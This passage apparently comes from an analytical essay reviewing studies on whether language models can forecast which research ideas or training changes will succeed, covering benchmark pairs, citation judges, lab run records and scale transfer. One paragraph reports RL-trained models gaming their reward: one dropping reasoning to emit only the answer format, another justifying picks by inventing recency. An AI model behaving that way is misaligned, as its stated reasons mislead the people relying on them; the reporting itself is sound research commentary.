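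The model is given a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and two ideas for reaching it. It must predict which idea will win on more of the benchmarks. The ideas might be, for example, two methods of jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules), and the winner is the one that succeeds more often. Each outcome is a comparison in the sense used so far, though somebody usually spent months on it.

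Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract ideas and scores from papers at leading conferences on machine learning, language, vision and robotics. They paired two ideas only if the same paper had tested both, since different papers may use different data or settings. They dropped ties and pairs with results on fewer than three benchmarks. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so the team took each description from the rival's original paper. They also told the language model to leave results out of the descriptions.

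The dataset has 6,000 pairs of ideas for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Students checked samples of the test pairs against the papers over four rounds, and the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair of ideas twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that guesses randomly each time scores 25%, and one that picks an idea at random and sticks to it scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored about 51% before training and 77.0% after. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained score as no better than guessing, but that may be too harsh. If GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers on 80% of pairs (an invented figure),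 it was right about 64% of those.

### What 6,000 comparisons taught

By the earlier count, a researcher's reading covers about 50,000 comparisons in 20 years, and the model improved this much with an eighth as many. This supports premise 5, that a machine extracts enough from each outcome, and the improvement didn't depend on the model seeing more outcomes than a person does.

But the 6,000 pairs may have taught the model little about research. GPT-4.1 had already been trained on much of the literature, and the pairs may mostly have taught it to apply that knowledge to this kind of question. Wen and colleagues also describe the training as eliciting a capability. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older, weaker model whose knowledge ends in September 2021, on the same pairs, and its score rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. GPT-4.1, which started with a better prior, gained about three times as much.

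Training on different numbers of pairs would help distinguish between the two explanations. If 600 pairs produced nearly all of the improvement, the other 5,400 would have taught the model little. Wen and colleagues report results for only one training set size, so their study doesn't show whether more outcomes would help.

Successful results are also more likely to be published, and authors usually tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. A model might therefore learn to recognise the idea that a paper was written to promote. If so, it would be much more accurate when the newer idea wins than when the older one does. Wen and colleagues found little difference between the two cases. Adding famous laboratories' names to the losing ideas did not mislead the model much either.

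Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest other shortcuts the trained model might be using, such as preferring ideas with more advanced mathematics, and tested 289 of them. The trained model's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where a shortcut favoured the winning idea and 68.5% where it favoured the losing one. The trained model therefore wasn't relying on any one of these shortcuts alone, though the researchers accept that it may use others. Some of the gap in accuracy may be legitimate, if more specialised ideas really do win more often.

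Unpublished ideas provide a better test because they include failures. An earlier study had collected 35 new ideas for prompting language models, about half from an AI system and half from human specialists. Researchers then spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Wen and colleagues compared each idea with its baseline, the existing method it was meant to beat, and had 33 pairs after removing ties. Their model picked the winner in 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%). The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes both chance and the model's 77% on published ideas. The paper doesn't report how often the baseline won, so always picking the baseline might have done as well.

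### Experts at chance

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, who had written about 19 papers each on average. The 45 pairs covered five topics, with five specialists judging each topic's pairs and spending about nine minutes on each answer. The specialists' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%), even though the model had to answer correctly with each pair shown in both orders and the specialists answered only once.

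With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could lie between about 35% and 63%, and the model's between 50% and 77%. If the two sets of answers were independent, a gap of seven pairs would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The comparison suggests that the model is better but doesn't establish it.

The paper's 60.0% ceiling for people comes from taking the best expert in each topic, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. The best of five people tossing coins over nine pairs would be right about 69% of the time, so the 60.0% isn't evidence of skill. The experts did share some opinions, but these didn't predict the results. Individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with 69% for coin tosses, which often match because each vote helps to form the majority.

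The experiment shows that specialists who read two summaries without running any experiments have, at best, a modest ability to pick the winner. It doesn't show that they choose badly in their own work, where they know the code, remember what went wrong last month and can run a small test before committing. The pairs also contain few bad ideas, since someone had thought each one worth building and a conference had accepted the paper. The experiment therefore barely tests their ability to reject bad ideas.

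Experts agree more when they have time to talk. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, and estimate that people agree on 77% of them. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60%. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so *TASTE* measures only whether a model shares the experts' taste. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study also shared some opinions, but were right no more often than chance.

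### Small models and leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tests whether much smaller models can learn the same skill. Its outcomes come from Papers with Code, a website with leaderboards that ranked published methods by their score on a benchmark. Each question names a single benchmark, because the right answer can depend on which one is used. One audio method, for instance, ranked first on one sound-classification benchmark and much lower on another.

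Mule and colleagues trained on 10,619 pairs and tested on 869, all but a few from language tasks. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 20.1% before training and 77.1% after. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training. These scores count a pair as correct only if the model is right in both orders. Coin tosses would score about 25% under that rule, so the untrained Qwen3-8B did no better than chance.

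The training pairs overlap, so they hold less information than their number suggests. A leaderboard of ten methods yields up to 45 pairs from only ten scores. The 10,619 training pairs came from at most 2,893 ideas, so each idea appeared in about seven pairs on average. Mule and colleagues also kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations, which removed the closest comparisons.

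Leaderboards also mix results from different papers and years, which Wen and colleagues had avoided. A later method often runs on a larger or better base model, so it may win even if its idea is no better. In the test set, the newer idea won in 55% of the pairs, the older one won in 21%, and the rest were from the same year. A rule that always picked the newer idea, and guessed when the years matched, would score about 67%, which is better than GPT-5 but ten points below the trained model.

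The descriptions contained no dates, but a model can often tell an idea's age from the techniques it uses. The trained model was right on 84.9% of pairs when the newer idea won, 69.7% when the older one did and 65.4% when both were from the same year. It had therefore learned more than to pick the newer idea, but age probably accounts for part of its success. Length mattered less: the model was right on 78.5% of pairs when the longer description won and 75.8% when the shorter one did. Rewording the winning idea raised the score slightly, to 80.4%, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned to recognise the phrasing.

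Mule and colleagues also tried to train models to explain their choices. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions and let the models develop their own reasoning. Partway through training, one version stopped reasoning and gave only its answer in the required format. Another often justified its choice by calling an idea more recent, although it was given no dates. A third wrote coherent explanations and scored 71.4%, about six points below the model that gave no reasons. Wen and colleagues had also found no benefit from training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning.

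The skill only partly carried over to other fields. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the model that had scored 77.1% fell to 45.7%, about level with GPT-5 at 46.0%. The drop was partly because the new set included close contests. Mule and colleagues also tested their models on Wen and colleagues' pairs, where the best version scored 67.5%, well above GPT-4.1 before training but below the 77.0% GPT-4.1 reached after training on Wen and colleagues' own pairs. Training on more outcomes didn't make up for a smaller base model and a different kind of pair, though their effects can't be separated.

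The base model mattered within the study too. Llama 3.1, another open model with 8 billion parameters, reached only 56.5% after training on the same pairs.

### Citations as the outcome

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of papers and counted the one with more citations as the better. Databases count citations automatically, whereas finding out which of two methods works better requires an experiment. Tong, Li and colleagues could therefore assemble 720,341 pairs, 120 times as many as Wen and colleagues had. They started from 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same time. Physics accounted for 83% of the pairs and computer science for about 10%.

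Each label reflects how a whole project fared, not just a run or a comparison. Training on published results is therefore the closest anyone has come to giving a machine the million project outcomes that people often contrast with the smaller number in a human career. It required no new experiments, because scientists had already done the projects.

Tong and colleagues trained models by showing them the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers in a pair and rewarding correct choices. Their 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, again counting an answer as correct only if the model was right with the papers in both orders. It scored higher than every general-purpose model they tested, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. On papers from 2025, published after the training data ended, it scored 83.1%.

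Tong and colleagues also report that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. They recorded these scores during training, so a model that had seen more pairs had also taken more training steps. The results therefore don't separate the effect of more outcomes from the effect of more training.

To see how well taste transfers between fields, Tong and colleagues also trained each model on computer science alone (75,530 pairs) and tested it on all fields. The full data contained about 9.5 times as many outcomes, so comparing the two sets of scores shows more cleanly what the extra outcomes added.

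| Base model | Before training | 75,530 pairs, computer science only | 720,341 pairs, all fields | Gain from the extra pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.3% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 6.7 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 28.0% | 68.2% | 72.8% | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2% | 72.2% | 76.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | −0.3 |
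| Qwen3, 4 billion | 58.1% | 68.9% | 77.3% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7% | 76.4% | 82.7% | 6.3 |

The test has 1,000 pairs, so a difference of up to about three points could be chance. In the Qwen2.5 family, the extra outcomes helped the small models but made no measurable difference to the two largest, even though most of the test covered fields those models had not trained on. Both Qwen3 models clearly improved. The larger one uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, which may be why its result was more like a small model's.

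A large model may need only 75,000 outcomes from one field to learn nearly everything that titles and abstracts can reveal about citations. The smaller Qwen3 model gained about 8.6 points per tenfold increase in training pairs. Another tenfold increase would require seven million pairs, and the new pairs would mostly reuse the same papers because the pool has only about two million.

### Attention and merit

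A paper can collect citations because it is right and useful, but also because its topic became fashionable, its authors are well known, or many later papers criticise it. Matching papers by subfield and date removes some of these influences. Tong and colleagues also tested pairs of papers by the same computer scientist from the same quarter and subfield, then pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved both Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so fame and broad topic can't explain the whole gain. The researchers acknowledge that other biases remain.

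The trained models also predicted two outcomes they had never trained on. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% at picking the better-reviewed of two conference submissions, and 86.3% at picking which of two papers had drawn more attention online. The review test used only papers near the top or bottom of each year's ratings, and the untrained model already scored 76.8% on it. The review result suggests that the model learned something about merit, and the attention result that it learned what people notice, although good papers tend to get both good reviews and online attention.

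A more basic problem is that abstracts are written after the work is finished. An abstract that reports a large improvement on a well-known benchmark reveals that the project succeeded, which someone choosing a project can't yet know. A model trained on abstracts could help a reader decide which new papers to read first, but its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would choose among projects nobody has started.

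### A negative result

*TastyBench*, a study posted in late 2025 or early 2026, tried to remove the results from papers before language models compared them. It covered 38 papers from early 2024 that used reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers ranked the papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gathered citations over their first 15 months. A language model then reduced each abstract to its core idea, and other models compared the ideas in pairs. The researchers turned those choices into a ranking and measured its correlation with the citation ranking.

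Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. It made little difference whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or which had gathered citations faster. Summaries of 300 to 400 words, made from the full text of 25 of the papers, didn't help much either. The correlation reached 0.525 when Gemini 2.5 Pro read the whole introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results. The researchers concluded that these models do not have superhuman taste, but did not think they could safely say the models' taste was worse than a person's, because no people had taken the test.

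This contradicts Tong and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. The models in *TastyBench* weren't trained on citations. They also had to rank papers on one narrow topic, all with at least 20 citations, whereas Tong and colleagues tested pairs in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. With 38 papers, a correlation below about 0.32 can't be distinguished from zero, so the test could have missed a weak skill. Still, the models did better when the text included hints about the results, which is a reason to suspect that the results in abstracts account for part of Tong and colleagues' high scores. Training the same model on abstracts with and without their results would show how large that part is.

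### Choosing and finding

A model that picks the better of two ideas 77% of the time could be valuable to a team with fifty ideas and enough compute to test six. Suppose the ideas' true values and the model's forecasts both follow a bell curve. If the model ranks a random pair correctly with probability a, then choosing the six ideas with the best forecasts achieves a share sin(π(a − ½)) of the improvement that perfect foresight would bring over a random choice. That share is 75% at 77% accuracy, a little over 40% at 64% (Wen and colleagues' result on both the expert comparison and the unpublished ideas), and about zero at the experts' 49%. The team's list would include weaker ideas than those in published papers, which might make the choice easier, but the model has had almost no training on weak ideas.

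The calculation takes the fifty ideas as given, but if none of them is much good, even a perfect judge can only pick the best of a poor list. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took a set of human papers, gave language models the earlier work that had probably inspired each one, and asked for a new idea. The models' ideas tended to connect and combine existing approaches, while the human papers covered a wider range. A judge trained on published results can't correct this by itself, because it only ranks the ideas it receives.

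Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to train a 30-billion-parameter model to suggest follow-ups to recent papers, rewarding the suggestions the judge preferred. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained model's idea to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from a judge with no training on citations, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the citation judge's 720,341 training pairs. The panel judged the ideas by how many citations they seemed likely to get, and nobody carried any of them out.

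## Using past runs to choose the next experiment

A laboratory's own records have two advantages over published results. They include the changes that failed, and they all start from recipes the laboratory knows in full. Wang and colleagues tested how much putting such records in the prompt helps Claude Opus 5 forecast the next experiment.

### From a record to a forecast

Each record covers one run. It describes the setting in detail, including the compute budget, the starting recipe's measured scores and the evaluation method. It shows the change as the lines of code or configuration that differ from the starting recipe, and gives the result both as raw scores and as a gain over that recipe.

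Wang and colleagues gave the model the target setting, the proposed change and the full text of the records they allowed it to see, then asked it to predict the median gain as a single number. The model could reason before answering, but it couldn't search the web or run code. They also told it not to guess from the labels or order of the records.

In each of five settings, they split the records once into two parts. They gave the model one part and had it forecast the gains in the other. They also had the model make the same forecasts without any records, and gave the records it had used to two simple statistical methods. Nearest neighbours predicts the median gain of the most similar past changes. Ridge regression estimates an effect for each feature of a change and adds the effects up. The table shows the rank correlation between forecast and measured gains.

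| Setting | Records supplied | Changes forecast | Claude, no records | Claude, with records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (OLMo3) | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Diffusion language model, which fills in masked text | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Training a model on mathematics | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
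| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Running a finished model faster | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Claude reached an average correlation of 0.51 using only its prior knowledge, and the statistical methods reached 0.56 or 0.60 using only the records. Claude with the records reached 0.77, so it was combining its prior knowledge with the records. In the last setting, its average error fell from 13.2 to 1.3 tokens per second.

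Some of this improvement may come from copying the results of very similar changes in the records. Wang and colleagues describe removing close matches to the test changes only for their tests across settings. The nearest-neighbours method can do little except copy from similar changes, yet it scored 0.78 on OLMo3. This suggests that many of the test changes there had close matches in the records. On the diffusion model, it scored only 0.49 while Claude scored 0.78, so copying can't explain most of the improvement in that setting.

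### Records from other settings

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, of whether records help in a setting that has none of its own. They used five small language-model settings and took each in turn as the target. They gave Claude 244 records from the other four settings and had it forecast the results of 71 changes in the target. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 without records to 0.73 with them. The 244 records probably contain far fewer than 244 separate lessons, because they seem to cover the same 61 changes tried in four settings. Four of the five settings have 132 records each, and holding out 71 leaves 61 per setting.

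The right-hand columns of the next table show how well each method chose among changes. Wang and colleagues randomly divided the test changes into pools of 16 and had each method pick three from each pool. The loss is the gain of the best change in the pool minus the gain of the best of the three picks, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Target setting | Correlation, no records | Correlation, with records | 95% interval for the difference | Loss, no records | Loss, with records |
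|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3, 100 million parameters | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.02 to 0.28 | 4.27 | 2.24 |
| OLMo3, 190 million | 0.72 | 0.78 | −0.07 to 0.18 | 1.64 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.002 to 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.05 to 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Nanochat | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.04 to 0.27 | 4.94 | 2.22 |

Marin had the weakest result. The interval for its improvement in correlation includes zero, and Claude's picks were slightly worse with records than without. Noise doesn't obviously explain this, since identical runs varied less in Marin than in any of the other four settings. The interval for the larger OLMo3 model also includes zero, and its forecasting errors were larger on average with records.

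On Nanochat, the statistical methods did worse than chance when they used the records. Their rank correlations were negative (−0.17 for nearest neighbours and −0.12 for ridge regression), and picking changes by nearest neighbours lost almost twice as much as picking at random. For example, nearest neighbours wrongly forecast a gain for the Muon variant described earlier. A larger archive can make a learner more confident in its mistakes if it can't tell when a record applies. Claude improved with the same records, presumably because it could take the difference between recipes into account.

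### What better forecasts are worth

Random picking lost an average of 11.1 thousandths of a bit per byte across the five targets. Claude lost 2.5 without records and 1.2 with them, which Wang and colleagues report as a 52% reduction. But Claude's prior knowledge alone removed 77% of the loss from random picking, and adding the records raised this to 89%.

The remaining losses are also smaller than the noise between identical runs, which has a standard deviation of three to six thousandths. The 78% reduction on Qwen3 highlighted in the paper's abstract amounts to 0.7 thousandths, about a seventh of the standard deviation there. Since each record is a single run, which of the 16 changes scores best depends partly on chance.

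Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer search on OLMo3. In each of eight rounds, 16 new changes became available and the model picked three to try, or 24 of 128 in all. It received the results before the next round. A model that began with 244 records from the same setting ended with a best gain 15.8% higher than one that began with none. With 244 records from the four other settings, the best gain was 11.6% higher, nearly three-quarters of the benefit of records from the same setting.

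These percentages measure only the benefit of starting with records, because the model that started without them also learned from its own picks during the search. The five repetitions of the search overlap heavily because they all drew their 128 changes from the same pool of 231, so the gap between 15.8% and 11.6% could easily be chance. The model also chose from a fixed list of changes and did not propose any itself.

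A forecast costs little compared with the experiment it might replace. Scoring 16 changes cost about $6.30, or 5% of the price of one typical experiment in the collection.

### Hundreds of records, not millions

The improvements within a setting came from between 34 and 536 records. The hypothetical researcher in the earlier count launches 1,040 runs over 20 years, so the machine learned from fewer runs than one person sees. That supports premise 5, that a machine extracts enough from each outcome, but it makes premise 3, that a machine can see very many outcomes, less important for this kind of task. If 320 records bring the rank correlation to 0.90, a million more from the same setting can add at most 0.10.

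Forecasts of the size of effects have more room for improvement. On OLMo3, Claude's forecasts with records were off by an average of 0.020 bits per byte, while chance variation between runs would account for only about 0.004 to 0.006. Forecasts in new settings could also improve. Wang and colleagues didn't give the records to any human researchers, so nobody knows whether a person who had read the same 320 records would have forecast better or worse.

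On OLMo3, records helped more than switching to a stronger model. Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models, whose rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. The lowest-scoring model with records, Mistral Large 3, beat the highest-scoring model without them.

However, that comparison is stronger evidence for the value of the records than for the weak model's ability. With the same records, ridge regression scored 0.67 and nearest neighbours scored 0.78, though neither method uses prior knowledge of neural networks. Mistral Large 3 did worse than both. A good prior still matters when the records are available, since it took a strong language model to improve on nearest neighbours and reach 0.90.

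### Forecasts without any records

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* measures how well models predict results from prior knowledge alone. The researchers chose eight small tasks from past Kaggle competitions, such as identifying dog breeds in photographs and forecasting taxi fares. Three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight Kimi K3) proposed and implemented changes to a middling solution for each task. Of the 288 ideas, 269 produced usable results.

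To get a mix of good and bad outcomes, the researchers asked the models for ideas, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it. The bad ideas had to be ones a competent researcher might propose in good faith. The models often misjudged their own proposals. When asked for improvements, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 only 52%.

Five models then forecast the score after each change. They received the task, the current code and its score, the idea, and the edited lines of code, but no records of other experiments. The main measure was R², the share of variation that forecasts and outcomes have in common. It is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship.

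| Model | R² | Share of ideas with the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

If forecasts and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a model's top-ranked idea gives on average √R² times the gain of the best idea. For Opus 5.5 that is about 70%. This figure may overstate the models' skill, because half of the ideas came from a request for bad ones. A team choosing among ideas that were all meant to work would see a narrower range of outcomes and find the ideas harder to tell apart.

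Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on spotting toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times larger, as a change meant to harm the model. Opus 5.5 predicted substantial harm, but the score improved by one standard deviation of the outcomes on that task.

Each idea ran only once, so nobody knows what score a perfect forecaster would get. But Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 also separately implemented the same 66 ideas, and their scores were identical for 25 and within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58. Noise therefore probably explains only a small part of what the models failed to predict.

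### Whether the forecasts are too small

The same paper reports that every model underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, the best model had forecast about 1.2 on average and the worst about 0.5. Opus 5.5's forecasts, plotted against the measured changes, have a slope of 0.61, while perfect forecasts would have a slope of 1.

Some of this would happen to any sensible forecaster, because someone who is unsure how an idea will turn out should forecast something close to the average, and the most extreme outcomes will usually exceed those forecasts. A forecaster whose estimates are correct on average, with an R² of 0.49, would have a slope of 0.49. By that standard, Opus 5.5 forecast effects that were slightly too large.

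A team deciding what to run needs the reverse slope, which is how much improvement to expect from a given forecast. It equals R² divided by the slope in the paper, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5. When Opus 5.5 forecasts an improvement of one standard deviation, the team should expect about 0.8 standard deviations. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.7 for the other four models. A team could correct for the overestimate by shrinking the forecasts, which wouldn't change the ranking of the ideas on a task.

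### How much reasoning helps

The two papers appear to disagree about reasoning. Wang and colleagues stress that it added little compared with records, while *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* reports gains for the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

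The results are closer when both are expressed as correlations. An R² of 0.35 corresponds to a correlation of 0.59 and an R² of 0.49 to one of 0.70, so reasoning added 0.11 for Opus 5.5. In the OLMo3 test described earlier, it added 0.04 for Opus 5 without records. Both studies found that reasoning helps a strong model with no records to read. The difference in the size of the gain may not be real, since the uncertainty range for the larger gain extends almost to zero. The tasks may also contribute to the difference. The Kaggle solutions are short programs using standard methods, and a model can work out much of what a change will do by reading the code. It is harder to work out from code how a new way of training a language model will affect ten benchmark scores.

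Only Wang and colleagues compared reasoning with records, and they found that records helped much more. Once the model had the records, raising the reasoning setting from low to high added less than 0.01. A team starting in a new area without records would benefit more from extra reasoning.

### Forecasting in the middle of a project

Most research choices fall between these two cases, with a few earlier results available. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models forecast in this situation, using 1,173 experiments from 120 attempts at four of their tasks. They gave models the descriptions and scores of the earlier experiments in the same attempt, always at least two, and had them forecast the score of the next one.

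Jaffe and Sherburn divided each forecast's error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next in that attempt, so an error of 1 means the forecast missed by that typical change. Using the last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gave 0.561. They reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.211. The best models have an error of around 0.41, about halfway between 0.608 and 0.211.

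The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. By contrast, the models' overall taste in the same study, measured by how little compute they needed, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Better forecasts of scores can't easily explain such a sudden acceleration, so the models have probably also become better at thinking of experiments or at interpreting the results.

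### Choosing for a research agent

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested whether better choices lead to better final results. They used a research agent at Meta that improves its solution to a task step by step. Normally the agent writes one new version of its program, runs it and continues from whichever version has scored best. In the test, it wrote 15 versions at each step, a language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. For each comparison, the language model saw both versions' plans and code, along with earlier solutions from the same search and their scores.

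Foster and colleagues gave the agent 24 hours on one processor for each of 20 tasks and repeated each task ten times. One open model, Qwen3.6-27B, both wrote and judged the versions, so any improvement had to come from the added selection step. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best published result.

| How the agent chose among 15 versions | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
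| Judge reads code and past solutions | 0.711 |
| Judge also runs short pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Run all 15 and keep the best on validation data | 0.748 |

The last row is an oracle, which shows how much perfect selection could achieve. It ran every version but counted only the time for the winner. Reading alone captured 42% of the possible improvement, and pilot experiments brought this to 70%. A randomly chosen run with either judge beat a randomly chosen run without a judge 59% of the time, but the 95% intervals start barely above 50%, so the evidence is only just strong enough to show that the judges help at all. With either judge, the agent reached its usual 24-hour score in about 15 hours.

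Even the oracle gained only 0.064, because perfect selection can't help much when the options are limited. The oracle also always chose the version with the best immediate score, but a version that scores worse at first may lead to better ones later.

### The effect of showing more past solutions

To study the judge without running new searches, Foster and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of versions from old searches on 40 other tasks. The judge had to predict which version in each pair eventually led to the better result. Its accuracy rose consistently when they gave it more past solutions with their scores or let it reason more. So reasoning can still help a judge that has past results, although the OLMo3 test might suggest otherwise.

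The judge's written arguments give a hint about why past results help. The judge was right 81.2% of the time when it cited five or more past scores, and 65.1% of the time when it cited none. The cases where it cited five or more may have been easier because the earlier results settled the question. The judge was slightly less accurate when it made arguments about the network's design (64.7%) than when it didn't (67.3%).

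Short pilot experiments improved accuracy more than combining the arguments of several models. Three leading models that only read the material were right on 65% to 67% of the pairs, and combining their arguments raised this to 69%. When GPT-5 could also spend five minutes on pilot experiments, its accuracy rose from 64.7% to 78.5%. Four hours of experiments raised it only to 84.0% and would have used up much of the agent's budget. One quick result that bears directly on the choice can therefore be more useful than many older results about something else. However, the pairs come from searches that favoured versions with good early scores, which may make pilot results look more useful than they are.

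### Next steps in real research sessions

The decision points from Anthropic's coding sessions, described earlier, are closer to everyday research than any of these tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the researchers had been investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged whether the person or the model being tested had the better idea for the next step. When the person had taken a detour, Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons.

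The moments were chosen because people had gone wrong at them, so people were bound to do badly. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the person's choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time. When the person's next step was already strong, the models beat it only about 20% of the time.

Suppose a share d of all decision points are like the detours and the rest are like the strong moments. A model that wins 64% of the time at the detours and 20% at the strong moments would win 0.20 + 0.44d of the time overall, which is more than half only if d is above 68%. Anthropic doesn't say how common detours are, but skilled researchers presumably don't go astray at two-thirds of their decisions. A model could still be a useful adviser if it or its user could tell which decisions were going wrong, but in the test Anthropic picked them out in hindsight.

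Claude may have favoured Claude's suggestions when judging them. The result on the strong moments counts against a simple bias of this kind, which would have helped the models there too. Hindsight may be the bigger problem. The judge had seen the person's detour fail in the first set and the person's strong step succeed in the second, but nobody had tried the model's suggestions. That could make the models look too good in the first set and too bad in the second.

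The improvement from Claude Opus 4.5's 51% to Mythos Preview's 64% came from changes between the two models. Again, larger collections of outcomes in the prompt played no part, because each model saw only the session at hand. Anthropic doesn't say whether the changes included training on records of research.

### No curve from hundreds to hundreds of thousands

If the argument from numbers is right, taste should keep improving as records accumulate. The most direct test would be to plot the accuracy of forecasts about research changes against the number of records, from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand. No published study seems to have done this.

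The settings of Wang and colleagues can't substitute for such a curve, because each is a different kind of experiment and some kinds may be easier to learn. The rank correlation did rise more where the model had more records: by 0.14 with 34 records, by about 0.27 with 180 or 320, and by more than 0.3 with 457 or 536.

Song and colleagues came closest, using Google's tuning logs. As they trained models on more studies, the average error kept falling, until it was lower than that of every traditional method trained on a single study. Their graph counts whole studies, each of which may hold hundreds of trials. For Google's data, they measured the error on studies that the model had partly seen in training. The models also predicted the results of particular settings, such as a learning rate, not whether a new method was worth trying. Tong and colleagues used far more outcomes, but those outcomes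 were citations.

The lower end of the missing curve would be cheap to measure. Someone with the OLMo3 records could repeat the 160 forecasts with 10, 30, 100 and 320 records in the prompt, for about $60 or less each time. The upper end would cost far more, since 100,000 runs of that small model would take about $5.4 million of processor time. If accuracy levelled off after a few hundred records, a large archive would be valuable mainly for the variety of settings it covers. If accuracy kept rising with each tenfold increase in records, a company with a million of them would have an advantage that no individual researcher could match.

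## Whether small experiments teach the right lessons

Nearly all the records described so far come from small models, because large ones cost too much to train thousands of times. Anyone who learns from these records is relying on scale transfer, meaning that changes that improve results in small training runs also improve them in large ones. Premise 4, that the outcomes are informative about the choices that matter, depends heavily on scale transfer, because an AI company's most expensive choices concern its largest models.

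### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose a team compares two training recipes, A and B, by their loss, or average prediction error. Let x be the compute of a run relative to a small one, and suppose the losses are:

A = 2 + x^−0.10

B = 2 + 1.1x^−0.12

As compute increases, the losses of both recipes approach a floor of 2. B starts further above the floor but approaches it faster. The losses are equal when x^0.02 = 1.1, which gives x = 1.1^50, or about 117. B has the higher loss below that point and the lower loss above it.

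| Compute (x) | Loss with A | Loss with B | B minus A | Compute A needs to match B, as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.100 | 0.100 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2.794 | 2.834 | 0.040 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 2.631 | 2.633 | 0.002 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 2.501 | 2.480 | −0.021 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.398 | 2.364 | −0.034 | 2.4 |

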